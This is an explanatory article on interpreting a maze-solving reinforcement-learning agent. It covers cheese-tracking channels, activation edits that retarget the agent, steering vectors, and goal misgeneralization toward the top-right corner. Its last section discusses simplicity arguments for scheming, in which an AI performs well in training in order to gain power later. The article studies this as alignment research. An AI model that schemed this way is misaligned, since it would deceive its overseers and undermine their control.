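A belief in this sense is information about how things are, which an agent could use in pursuit of any goal. A motivation is what makes the agent act to bring about one outcome over another. Someone can know where the post office is without wanting to go there. In experiments, however, the two are easy to confuse. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* observes that one can redirect an agent with a fixed objective by changing its information about the world. A program that always calculates the shortest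 route to the cheese will go somewhere else if one overwrites its record of where the cheese is, although its goal is still the cheese. The mouse's move to a false location after resampling is therefore compatible with describing channel 55 as either a belief or a motivation.

Turner replied by defining "cheese-seeking motivation" functionally, as shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a nearby area of the maze, which follows the cheese if there is any. Under this definition, channel 55 belongs to such a computation, so changing it changes part of the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't motivations themselves, so someone who examines these operations one at a time will always be tempted to ask where the real motivation is.

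This second point is sound, and the reader accepted it. But the definition is too broad to settle the question about channel 55. The network's first layers, which pick out yellow pixels, are also part of the computation that draws the mouse towards the cheese, so by the same reasoning they would be part of the motivation. Someone could accept Turner's definition and still think that channel 55 provides the cheese's location while something later in the network provides the attraction.

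Grietzer's more specific reason for speaking of motivation was that different channels that mark the cheese, such as 42 and 88, seem to start computations that each encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer compared each channel to a perceptual gate for one of these computations. If this is right, each of the eleven channels is tied to its own tendency to pursue the cheese, and the overall motivation is the sum of these tendencies. The channels would then be more than copies of one record that the rest of the network uses.

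The evidence for separate gates is thin so far. Edits to channel 88 had much the same effect as edits to channel 55, so the case rests largely on channel 42. That channel does seem different, both in Mini's analysis and in the team's edits, where it influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. But the team wrote that it did not understand when the channel's positive activations strongly steer the mouse.

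The reader agreed that editing a belief redirects this agent, but was mainly concerned that it won't be a dependable way to control a more capable one. In the maze, where the mouse goes corresponds in a simple way to where the network registers cheese. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond to a false belief in many ways, and an experimenter couldn't reliably predict which. It is also unclear which false belief would make an agent carry out an instruction such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". The reader thought that an agent might have other parts that allow this kind of control, and would reserve the word "values" for those. The classic example is a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each outcome, though the reader acknowledged that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

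Turner agreed that belief edits would not give scalable control, but said the main aim of the work was to learn how training builds up motivations inside a network, and so how to design training that produces the intended ones. The disagreement is thus partly about words, but there is also a factual question about where in the network the position of the cheese turns into a tendency to go there.

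### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The route to the cheese depends on the walls, but resampling the eleven channels with values from a maze with different walls left the preferred move at the decision square unchanged in 89 per cent of cases. The channels can therefore contain little information about the route. This favours the view that they mainly record a position, and that the network computes the move from it later.

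The effect of the corner must also arise at least partly in later layers. The mouse is much less likely to go for cheese far from the top right, yet the activations in this layer can't reflect how far away the corner is once the distance exceeds about eight squares. One could test this directly by comparing channel 55's activations at the cheese in mazes where the mouse goes for it and mazes where the mouse ignores it. If the activations are equally strong in both, the channel marks where the cheese is whether or not the mouse will pursue it. If they are weaker for ignored cheese, the channel already partly reflects how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse.

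Another reader proposed a way to find the layer where perception ends. Erasing the cheese from the picture trivially makes the mouse behave as if there were no cheese. Removing the trace of the cheese from a later layer should have the same effect while the network is still mainly decoding the picture. The reader argued that the network must have begun planning its moves by the layer where this stops working. The team worked with a single layer, so its results don't show where that happens.

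By the last convolutional layer, the network's activations seem to already encode the direction of the next move. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Jan Betley compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, which made the path to the cheese lead up in the first and right in the second. The activations in channel 121 of that layer summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Channel 73 behaves the same way for moves to the right. Betley collected large mazes in which the mouse stood at a decision square and channel 73 was highly active. When the cheese was in the training region, it lay to the right in 98 per cent of the mazes. When it was elsewhere, it lay to the right in only 33 per cent, and in most of the rest the path to the top-right corner led right. The mouse's most likely move was to the right in 98 per cent of the mazes in each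 group.

These late channels thus correspond to a move, whichever target it leads to. They also influence behaviour. When Betley set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese 52 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent. One could still describe high activity in this channel either as a push to go up or as a belief, often false outside the training region, that the cheese lies that way. Betley's account of how the final layers use the channel fits the second description.

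Other networks may separate beliefs from plans more clearly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some of its channels are active on squares that the player will leave in a particular direction, so they represent parts of a plan and not just the positions of objects. If the maze network had channels that marked the squares of a planned route, they would be more likely to represent something beyond a belief than channels that mark only the cheese.

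Grietzer's idea of separate gates would need its own test. One could remove each of the eleven channels in turn and note in which mazes the mouse stops going for the cheese. If the channels hold copies of the same information, each removal should affect the same mazes, those where the choice was already close. If each channel opens a different computation, removing it should affect a particular kind of maze.

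In the maze game, the cheese is always worth reaching, so training never gave the network a reason to register cheese without approaching it. A record of where the cheese is would therefore look much like a record of where to go. The mazes that Brown and Young (2026) used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* could help tell the two apart. They trained agents to seek objects of a certain shape and colour, then placed two objects in each maze and counted which one the agent reached first. They measured preferences only from behaviour, but one could look inside such agents for channels that track each object. A channel that marks a red cross equally strongly in agents that seek it and agents that pass it by would represent only the cross's position. It would be much more natural to call the channel part of a motivation if its activity rose and fell with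 the agent's preference for the cross.

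## Redirecting the agent by editing the cheese channels

Resampling gives the network a false cheese location from a second maze. Turner thought of a more direct method: if the positive numbers in channel 55 draw the mouse towards the cheese, then writing a positive number elsewhere in the channel should draw the mouse there instead. He was so eager to try this that he forgot to write down a prediction first. The method often worked, and the team used the term "retargeting" for editing activations so that the agent heads for a square the experimenter has chosen.

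### Changing one activation

The simplest version changes a single activation out of 32,768:

1. Choose an open square in the maze.
2. Find the matching place in channel 55. The game grid is 25 squares wide and the channel 16, so both coordinates shrink by a factor of 16/25. A square 20 to the right and 10 up from the bottom left of the picture, counting any padding, lands at about 12.8 and 6.4.
3. Give the network the current picture and run the forward pass as far as the layer that contains channel 55.
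4. Overwrite the activation at that place with +5.5.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and pick a move from the resulting probabilities.
6. After the move, start again from step 3 with the new picture. The network has no memory, so without a fresh edit it would go back to its normal behaviour.

Channel 55 normally marks the cheese with values around 0.6, so +5.5 is about nine times the usual signal. Mini and colleagues chose this strength by hand after trying a range of values on a single maze. In their successful examples, the mouse passes up the real cheese and goes to the chosen square, even though the cheese is still in the picture and the other ten cheese-tracking channels still mark its true position. Channel 55 also still marks the real cheese, unless the experimenter erases that mark by setting the rest of the channel to −0.2. With that mark erased, the mouse was slightly less attracted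 to the real cheese.

After the edit, the mouse follows the corridors to its new target about as competently as it follows them to cheese. The edit specifies only a location, and the later layers still find a route there around the walls. In their March post, Mini and colleagues point out that the network could have used the position of the cheese to work out where the top right was, in which case contradictory marks in two channels might have ruined its navigation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to the route itself in another agent. Researchers changed the activations that represent a Sokoban agent's plan, which made it form and carry out a worse plan in levels that offered a shortcut.

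### Measuring how well retargeting works

To compare edits across many mazes, Mini and colleagues use the normalized path probability. Take the one shortest path from the start s₀ to a target square s_t that is t steps away. Let a_i be the move that continues along this path from square s_i, and π(a_i | s_i) the probability that the network gives to this move. The normalized path probability is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

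P(s_t) = [π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

The product in brackets is the probability that the mouse walks directly to the target. This product shrinks as paths get longer, so distant squares would score lower even if the mouse were just as likely to make each correct move. Taking the t-th root corrects for this, so a path on which every correct move has a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 whether it is five steps long or fifty.

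Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes to make the results less noisy, then targeted every open square in turn. The average score on 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set the matching activation in all eleven cheese-tracking channels to +1.0.

These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. If the correct move had a probability of 0.647 at each of 20 steps, the mouse would walk straight to the target with a probability of 0.647²⁰, or in about one run in 6,000. At 0.695 per step, it would do so in about one run in 1,450. A difference of less than 0.05 in the score thus makes a direct walk about four times as likely.

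The score can be misleadingly low because the mouse doesn't have to walk directly to the target. A mouse that stood still 30 per cent of the time and otherwise always took the correct step would score only 0.7, yet it would reach the target in nearly every episode. The score can also be misleadingly high. If the correct move has a probability of 0.95 at nineteen steps of a path but only 0.05 at the one fork that matters, the score is 0.82, although the mouse takes the right turn only one time in twenty. The averages also combine squares that are easy to target with squares that are nearly impossible. They are most useful for comparing edits on the same set of squares, which is how the paper mainly uses them.

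### Comparison with the unedited network and with real cheese

Some squares would score well without any edit, because the mouse tends to pass through them. Mini and colleagues therefore calculated the same score for the unedited network, again without cheese. They show the results as maps, with each square coloured by its score. In the unedited network, the high scores lie along the path from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top right, and scores fall off in the side branches. Editing channel 55 raises the scores of squares off this path, and editing all eleven channels raises them a little more.

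The team also tried an intermediate version, which sets one activation to +2.3 in each of seven channels that the paper labels "effective" and leaves out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99. Across maze sizes, editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 alone, even though each value was smaller. This fits the earlier evidence that the network spreads the cheese's position over many channels. When only channel 55 changes, the later layers get conflicting information, or none, from the other channels.

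Edits with smaller values are also better evidence of how the network ordinarily works. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes similar edits to a network that plays Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects keys to open locks. Setting one location in one channel to a fixed value could redirect that agent too, but most of the successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the channel normally produces. Such edits may exploit structure in the network that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour. The same doubt applies to +5.5 in channel 55. It applies less to +1.0, which is much closer to the channel's usual 0.6, and hardly at all to resampling, which redirected the mouse with values the network had computed itself.

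None of the edits attracted the mouse as strongly as real cheese. For comparison, Mini and colleagues left the network unedited, placed the cheese on each square in turn, and calculated the score for the path to it. The resulting map has the largest area of high scores. They reason that if the network tracked the cheese only through the eleven channels, editing those channels would probably attract the mouse as strongly as moving the cheese. Since it doesn't, they conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find.

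This is plausible, particularly since the team picked the eleven channels by eye. But even if no other channels mattered, the edit could have a weaker effect than real cheese because it is crude. Real cheese produces a patch of positive values, with a different strength and shape in each channel, while the edit writes the same number into one cell of each. The cells also don't line up with the maze squares. Parallel corridors can be two squares apart, or about 1.3 cells, so a slightly misplaced edit could attract the mouse to the wrong side of a wall.

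A cleaner test would be to run the network on the same maze with cheese on the target square, copy the activations of the eleven channels, and insert them into a forward pass without cheese. The channels would then carry everything they normally carry about cheese there. If real cheese still attracted the mouse more strongly, the difference would have to come from the other 117 channels. Until someone runs this test, the gap is good evidence that the edits miss something, but we can't tell from it how much of what they miss lies in undiscovered circuits.

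### Where retargeting fails

The most important limit is the target's distance from the path between the bottom left and the top right. Mini and colleagues measured this distance in steps through the maze and averaged the scores for the seven-channel edit over 100 mazes. The average score is about 0.9 for squares on the path, falls below 0.3 by 25 steps away, and levels off at around 0.2 farther out. A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would also score 0.2, but the edited mouse isn't necessarily moving at random. A path can get the same score from many steps the mouse is very likely to take and a few turnings it almost never takes. The figures for the greatest distances are noisier, because only large mazes have squares that far out.

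Distant squares also score low without an edit, so Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit makes even distant squares more likely destinations, though often not likely enough for the mouse to reach them.

Larger mazes were harder to retarget on average, though an early impression had been the reverse. For the March post, the team uploaded results for the first three mazes it generated, and the larger maze among them seemed to allow more retargeting. The edits had little effect in another of the three. When the team later applied the same channel 55 edits to a series of mazes of equal size, the mouse's most probable path didn't change in some of them.

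Channels 55 and 88 steer the mouse across more of the maze than channel 42, which works only in certain parts, possibly including the top-right corner.

In the March post, Mini and colleagues also reported that retargeting worked reliably in the top half of their main example maze and less well in the bottom half. They thought the pattern held in other mazes but had not measured it. A reader asked how often they could send the mouse to the top left or the bottom right of the largest mazes while the cheese stayed in the top right. Turner guessed that editing about eleven activations would work 50 per cent of the time for the top left and about 14 per cent for the bottom right, but said he hadn't run the statistics.

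The later measurements don't test this guess, because they group squares by distance from the path and not by corner. If Turner was right about the difference, distance from the path probably can't explain it. The maze generator isn't biased toward up over right, so the two corners should be equally far from the path on average. The difference would have to come from how the network itself treats the two corners.

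### What happens when the edit loses

In the examples of failed retargeting that Mini and colleagues give, the mouse goes to the top-right region, where the cheese was during training, rather than wandering near the start or getting stuck between two targets. The edited mouse often goes to the place marked in its cheese channels when that place is near the path to the corner, and mostly ignores it when it is far away. Neither goal alone would produce this behavior, since an agent that only wanted to reach the marked place would go there anywhere in the maze, and one that only wanted to reach the corner would ignore the mark.

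The pull towards the corner doesn't depend on visible cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and gave the picture to one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network still tended towards the top right, giving a step up a probability of more than 80 per cent. To check that it wasn't simply biased towards going up, they tried a maze in which the way to its apparent goal led left. It chose left with a probability of 96 per cent. Each result comes from a single maze, but both agree with the maps of the unedited network, which Mini and colleagues also made without cheese. So in the retargeting measurements, the edit was competing with the pull towards the corner, not with real cheese elsewhere.

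The mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right of the maze, so even an edit that imitated cheese perfectly would often fail there. In this respect, the edit's failures are evidence that it works through the same process as real cheese, though some may occur because the edit is weaker.

Activity late in the network suggests how the mouse can still go to the corner when the cheese channels mark another place. High activity in channel 121, for example, pushes the mouse up. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley found that this activity matched the way to the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the top right. An edit to channel 55 can add to the push towards a chosen square, but it may not remove the push that late channels like 121 often give towards the corner.

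The team's tuning suggests that the two pushes don't simply add up. If they did, a large enough value in channel 55 should overcome the push toward the top right anywhere in the maze, but the team settled on +5.5 instead of the largest value it could write. However, it tuned this strength on only one maze and doesn't report whether larger values stopped helping or made the mouse navigate badly. The experiments do show that the two influences are at least partly separable. When the cheese signal is moved to a place with no cheese, the mouse often goes there, but it still tends to go to the top right, and that tendency decides many of the cases in which the signal is too weak.

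## Steering vectors and the pull of the top-right corner

An experimenter has to know what channel 55 does in order to edit it. Turner's team had started with steering vectors, which require no such knowledge. To make one, an experimenter runs the network on two pictures that differ in a single respect and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The experimenter then adds or subtracts this difference during later forward passes. The team's first steering vector, the cheese vector, made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese and helped Grietzer find channel 55. Turner later found a second vector, which strengthens the mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner.

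### The cheese vector

Let A(m, c, x) stand for the activations in the layer with the cheese-tracking channels when the network receives a picture of maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at x. This is a list of 32,768 numbers. To compute the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues put the mouse on its starting square s₀ and compare the picture with the cheese to the same picture without it (∅):

v = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀)

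In every later forward pass on that maze, they replace the activations with

A′(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + α·v

and let the remaining layers finish. The number α sets the strength, so α = −1 subtracts the vector once and α = +1 adds it once.

The March post illustrates this with an imaginary network that has only two activations. Suppose they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). At the starting square, subtracting this vector from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), the same activations the network would have if the cheese were erased from the picture. If the mouse never moved, the method would be equivalent to erasing the cheese.

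But the mouse does move, and the activations change with each new picture while the vector stays the same. If the activations are (0, 0) at some later square, subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), but without cheese they might have been (−1, 0) or something else. Subtraction reproduces the cheese-free activations at a later square only if the cheese changes the activations there by the same amount as at the start.

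No activation in this layer can respond to both the mouse and the cheese if they are more than about seventeen squares apart, horizontally or vertically. In large mazes, the starting square and the mouse's current square can both be that far from the cheese, and subtracting the vector then has exactly the same effect as erasing the cheese. Closer to the cheese, and everywhere in smaller mazes, the outcome isn't known in advance.

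### Subtracting it in 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. When they subtracted the vector, the median probability of the step towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the step towards the corner rose substantially, and the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The step towards the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, where its probability rose by just 0.005. The team also tried other strengths, which made no appreciable difference.

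Any large disturbance halfway through a network might stop the mouse from reaching the cheese simply by disrupting its navigation. As a control, the team added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector, and the mouse's movements became incoherent. When the team subtracted the cheese vector instead, the mouse still found its way through the corridors, usually to the top-right region.

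The effect depends on the layer. Turner says the team subtracted the vector at every available layer and kept the one that gave interesting results. But the effect doesn't depend much on the particular network. Before looking at the other fourteen networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, Turner predicted with 80 per cent confidence that the method would visibly work on at least seven of them. It worked on every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the result for n = 2 was ambiguous because that network rarely does. The result for n = 14 was less clean, and Turner thought a smaller coefficient might have worked better. He judged these results by eye from maps of the mouse's preferred moves, and doesn't give statistics for each network.

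### Hiding the cheese at one place

The team first hypothesized that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. Adding it should then have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it had almost no effect on the probabilities at the decision squares. Part of the reason may be that the median probability was already 0.81 and could rise by at most 0.19, but half of the mazes started below the median and had more room for an increase.

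Grietzer then suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place. Adding it would strengthen the signal for cheese there, which might change nothing if that signal is already clear.

If this hypothesis is right, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place in the picture. The team named each maze after the number used to generate it. The vector from maze 0 also made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, which has different walls but the same cheese position. The same vector did nothing in maze 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues found that a vector often still worked if the cheese was up to two squares from its original position in either direction.

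The same short reach partly explains this. More than half of the numbers in the vector are exactly zero, so subtracting it can't affect how this layer responds to cheese on the far side of a large maze. But structure alone would allow the vector to act several squares away. The limit of about two squares fits better with the compact patches in the cheese-tracking channels, where two maze squares cover little more than one cell.

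A more direct test is to compare the mouse's behaviour after subtraction with its behaviour in the same maze without cheese. In mazes 0 and 12, the two were practically identical at every square. In maze 7 they differed visibly, and Mini and colleagues mention a few other mazes like it. They conclude that hiding the cheese approximates the vector's effect well but is "not the whole story".

Maze 7 is only 5 × 5 squares, so the mouse is always close to the cheese. The cheese's effect on the activations can therefore vary considerably with the mouse's position, and a vector computed at the starting square may be wrong elsewhere. This could explain the mismatch even if the vector contains only information about the cheese. Computing a new vector at each square would be a simple check, but it would make the test trivial, since the corrected activations would then equal the cheese-free ones by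 definition.

Mini and colleagues point out that Hilton and colleagues had already used small edits to a network to blind a CoinRun agent to particular objects. Hilton's group found its edits by optimisation, whereas computing the cheese vector takes only one subtraction.

### The top-right vector

A colleague told Turner that if such vectors were a general method, the maze network should have more than one. Turner agreed and gave himself a day to find another, although he had tried and failed in January. This time he used Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze's open corner is closer to the extreme top right. His first idea worked, though he had given it a 30 per cent chance.

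He took a maze m and made a copy m⁺ with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. The mouse stood on the starting square in both, and the cheese stayed where it was. The top-right vector is the difference:

u = A(m⁺, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀)

The October paper is inconsistent about this definition. The formula in its main text subtracts the opened-up maze from the original, and also removes the cheese from the opened-up maze. Adding that vector would strengthen the cheese signal and weaken whatever the new corridor contributes, which is the opposite of what the team wanted. An appendix subtracts the original from the opened-up maze. Turner's original post also lists the opened-up maze first, and says that the cheese stayed in place. Only the appendix's version makes sense of the results, so the formula in the main text is probably a mistake.

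Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to step towards the corner at the decision squares of the 100 mazes. It also changed some runs that had puzzled the team. In maze 0, where the mouse normally stops well below the corner, it continued to the extreme top right. Turner saw the same change in mazes 2 and 22. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, and it had none in maze 1, which is only 3 × 3 squares.

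Turner also varied the strength of the vector in maze 0. Adding half the vector had a minor effect, and adding all of it had a strong one. At five times the normal strength, the attraction was not much greater. At ten times, the behaviour was still roughly reasonable, but at twenty times it broke down, and the mouse became much more likely to move down or left at every square. These results support Turner's conclusion that adding more of the vector increases the attraction, but only over a narrow range.

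A top-right vector from one maze can be used in others. The vector from maze 0 worked well in maze 2. In maze 28, it drew the mouse up and then right, but not quite to the corner. A vector from the tiny maze 1 had a stranger effect in the much larger maze 60, where the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

The padding around small mazes puts the top-right corner of a 3 × 3 maze close to the centre of the picture. If the vector marks the place where that corner was, this may explain why adding it to a larger maze drew the mouse to the centre. The vector must in any case be local, because the two pictures used to compute it differ only in a few squares of wall, and the activations can differ only near those squares.

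Turner also combined the two vectors. When he subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors did not interfere, though they qualify this with "sometimes" in their appendix heading. The result is less surprising if each vector mainly changes the activations around one place, because the two edits would then barely overlap when the cheese is far from the corner. If so, they should interfere more when the cheese is close to the corner, which would be worth testing.

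### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. The two vectors thus have opposite asymmetries:

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector (maze with cheese minus maze without) | Almost none | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
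| Top-right vector (opened-up maze minus original) | Stronger pull to the corner | Almost none |

The definitions of the vectors suggest why subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector worked, while the opposite operations failed. The test mazes contained cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector moved the activations towards those for a maze without cheese. The mazes lacked the extra corridor, so adding the top-right vector moved the activations towards those for a maze with one. At the starting square, both operations produce exactly the activations of a real picture. The opposite operations exaggerate the presence of the cheese or the absence of the corridor, and the resulting activations don't correspond to any real picture.

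If this account is right, reversing the starting situation should reverse whether adding or subtracting a vector works. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to where the cheese would have been, much as the edits to the cheese-tracking channels do. Subtracting the top-right vector in an opened-up maze should weaken the pull to the corner. If either prediction failed, that would be evidence against the explanation.

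In one known exception, adding the cheese vector to the network trained with n = 6 increased cheese-seeking in maze 0, so an exaggerated signal can sometimes affect behaviour. Some of the probabilities measured at the decision squares also had little room to change. When the step towards the cheese has a probability of 0.81, the step towards the corner has a probability of at most 0.19, so it can't fall far.

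### Goal, heuristic or default

The experiments so far show a pull towards the corner but not what produces it. The corner could be a goal in the same sense as the cheese, with activations that encode the corner's location and later layers that use them to choose a route. The pull could also come from a movement heuristic, such as a preference for steps up and to the right, with no encoded destination. Or it could be a default that the mouse follows only when nothing else attracts it.

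Mini and colleagues report no channels that track the corner as the eleven cheese-tracking channels track the cheese. This is weak evidence that no such channels exist, because the team looked for activations that moved with the cheese, and the corner stayed in place. To find channels that track the corner, one could vary the size of the maze, or open and close corridors near the corner, and look for activations that follow the change.

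The network that Trim and Grayston tested went left when the way to the corner led left, which doesn't fit the simplest heuristic of always preferring up and right. A heuristic that fits this behaviour has to take account of where the corridors lead, so following it is much more like having a destination. But the destination may not be the exact corner square. A preference for paths that end somewhere in the upper right could also explain why the mouse sometimes stops partway up the right-hand side.

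In the cheese vector experiments, the mouse goes to the top right once the network no longer registers the cheese, as it would if the corner were only a default. But such a default should give way whenever there is visible cheese to pursue, and the mouse often goes past the turning to the cheese. The pull also varies in strength with the layout near the corner. Distant cheese might attract the mouse too weakly to displace the default, but the corner would then be competing with the cheese, much as a second goal would.

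Trim and Grayston used saliency maps to look for signs of this competition. These maps show which parts of a picture contribute most to a network's output. In a maze with the cheese in the bottom left, their map highlighted a broad area in the top right strongly and the cheese only slightly. The network gave a step to the right a probability of 69 per cent. This suggests that the top-right area influences the choice even when the cheese is elsewhere. However, the map also highlighted the mouse's position, and it doesn't show what the network computes from these pixels.

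Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a subgoal, a place the mouse visits on its way to the cheese. This would have been a sensible strategy in training, when the cheese was always near the corner. In one maze, the mouse started equally far from the cheese and the top-right boundary. It first moved away from the cheese towards the corner, although the saliency map highlighted the cheese. If the corner were a subgoal, the mouse should turn back for the cheese after reaching the corner. When Trim and Grayston placed the mouse there, it had a probability of about 51 per cent of moving down and less than 10 per cent of moving left, towards the cheese.

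That result also counts against the idea that the mouse simply wants to be in the corner, because it would then have stayed there. But with a larger cheese region, stopping in an empty corner never earned a reward in training. Each of these observations comes from a single maze, so they are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for establishing a new one.

The top-right vector provides the best evidence that the network detects something specific about the corner. Turner found that the method works only if the extreme corner is reachable, and that an isolated open square there is not enough. The network therefore seems to respond to a passage and not just to a light-coloured patch there. Since training mazes came in many sizes, it also needed some way to locate each maze's corner. Trim and Grayston found a possible basis for this in the first layer, where the maze's outer edges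 and corners produce different activation patterns from the walls and corners inside it. They caution that this difference may be a by-product of how convolutions treat the edge of an image.

Turner and his colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, and that the vector increases it. Turner counts this as wanting the corner, in the sense that it steers the mouse there in certain situations, but says he could imagine changing his mind. One reader proposed instead that the vector changes what the network detects in the maze. If the mouse already tends to go as far up and right as it can, a signal that a path reaches the corner would lead it there. Turner computed the vector from two pictures of the maze that differed only in the corridor to the corner, which favours the reader's account. But the network might store a priority for the corner in the activations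 near it, which would make the two accounts hard to tell apart.

The later attempt to localise the misgeneralization in the network's last convolutional layer found channels for moves, which seem to serve both targets, but none for the corner as a location. This shows where the wrong direction becomes visible, but not why channels such as 121 become active on the path to the corner.

The same work also suggests that the choice depends on many channels together. Setting sixteen of the channels that seemed most important to zero in one maze changed the mouse's preferred moves at many squares, but it would still have gone to the cheese rather than the corner. The test was crude, since some of these channels are never close to zero in normal operation. The researcher's explanation for the pull, which he called a wild guess, is that the network may have learned early in training to go to the corner,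 then learned to go to the cheese, and stopped changing once it succeeded every time, with the older tendency still partly in place. Researchers could check this with copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

Current evidence suggests that the mouse does more than habitually move up and right, because it finds its way to the top-right corner through winding corridors and responds to changes in the layout around it. But nobody has identified activations that encode the corner as a destination. It is therefore reasonable to call the corner a goal when describing the mouse's behaviour, but the evidence that the network represents it as a goal is weaker than the evidence for the cheese.

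### The same arithmetic in language models

The cheese vector led Turner to conjecture that similar arithmetic could deeply change properties of language models that matter for alignment. For example, one might subtract the activations for a prompt that invites unkind replies from those for a prompt that invites kind ones, and add this "niceness vector" to later forward passes. Early in 2023 he gave 60 per cent odds that such edits could quickly change a language model's tendencies; his estimate then fluctuated and was 65 per cent by March. The basic idea has held up, and researchers have since developed many versions of it, but it has not become a clearly better way to control a model than prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two small language models from Google's Gemma-2 family. No method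 that edits activations had a stronger effect than the main prompting method without also causing more side effects. The method most similar to the cheese vector, which subtracts the average activations for two sets of examples, was among the weaker ones. On the smaller model, it raised the score for expressing a chosen concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, and reduced fluency by 0.26, compared with 0.01. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering because one can adjust its strength continuously. They tested only concepts for a model to express in its answers, so it remains open whether one could subtract a tendency to deceive, as Turner more ambitiously hoped.

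## The argument that training selects the simplest goal, tested on the maze agent

Training rewarded the maze agent for reaching cheese near the top-right corner and left open what it would do when the cheese lay elsewhere. According to a common argument in AI alignment, one can predict how an agent will fill such a gap: of all the goals that fit its training, it acquires the simplest. The argument has four steps:

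1. A capable agent has a world model, which holds its information about how things are, a planner, which works out how to bring about outcomes, and one goal, which the planner serves.
2. Many different goals would earn full reward in training.
3. Training favours simple solutions.
4. Every capable agent needs much the same world model and planner, so the simplest agent is the one with the simplest goal. Training therefore produces the simplest goal that fits.

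Many goals fit the same training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can keep its abilities elsewhere but pursue the wrong goal. The maze game with the cheese fixed in the corner is such an environment.

Experiments support the claim that training favours simplicity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies of networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that most improves the result. These networks fit simpler functions from inputs to outputs earlier in training. Another study found that randomly chosen parameters tend to implement simple functions. The maze agent is mainly a test of the remaining assumption, that a capable agent has one goal.

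### Why the argument matters for scheming

Evan Hubinger, whose proposal led Langosco and colleagues to fix the cheese in the corner, used this argument in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He was discussing the possibility that a future AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later, which Joe Carlsmith calls scheming in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer knows that it is in training and expects that behaving well will let it pursue its own goal afterwards. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so training could select from a huge range of schemers' goals, including very simple ones.

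Hubinger adds up the complexity of an agent's parts:

complexity of agent ≈ complexity of world model + complexity of planner + complexity of goal

An agent with the training objective built in must encode the whole objective, however complicated it is. An agent that looks up the objective in its world model needs only a pointer to it, but the pointer has to be accurate. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as having many paperclips. Hubinger concludes that the schemer eventually becomes the simplest of the three as developers ask for more complicated behaviour. He doesn't necessarily expect real systems to divide into these parts, but he thinks conclusions from this picture will generalise. He also concedes that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which makes them slower.

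Robert Kirk objected in a comment on Hubinger's talk that a schemer, too, has to represent the training objective to perform well. Once the world model contains that representation, an honest agent's goal can refer to it, and may be no more complicated than the schemer's.

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the report, Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He imagines a network with a trillion parameters whose world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-digit binary number can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per digit, even a goal that needed no parameters to specify would save only 50, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

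Whether this saving is negligible depends on how training selects for simplicity. If training favors simpler goals because they free up parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matters. But if each additional binary digit halved the probability that training finds a goal, a goal that was 50 digits shorter would be 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times more likely. Hubinger himself says it is unclear whether the gap between schemers and honest agents is closer to 10 digits or 10,000.

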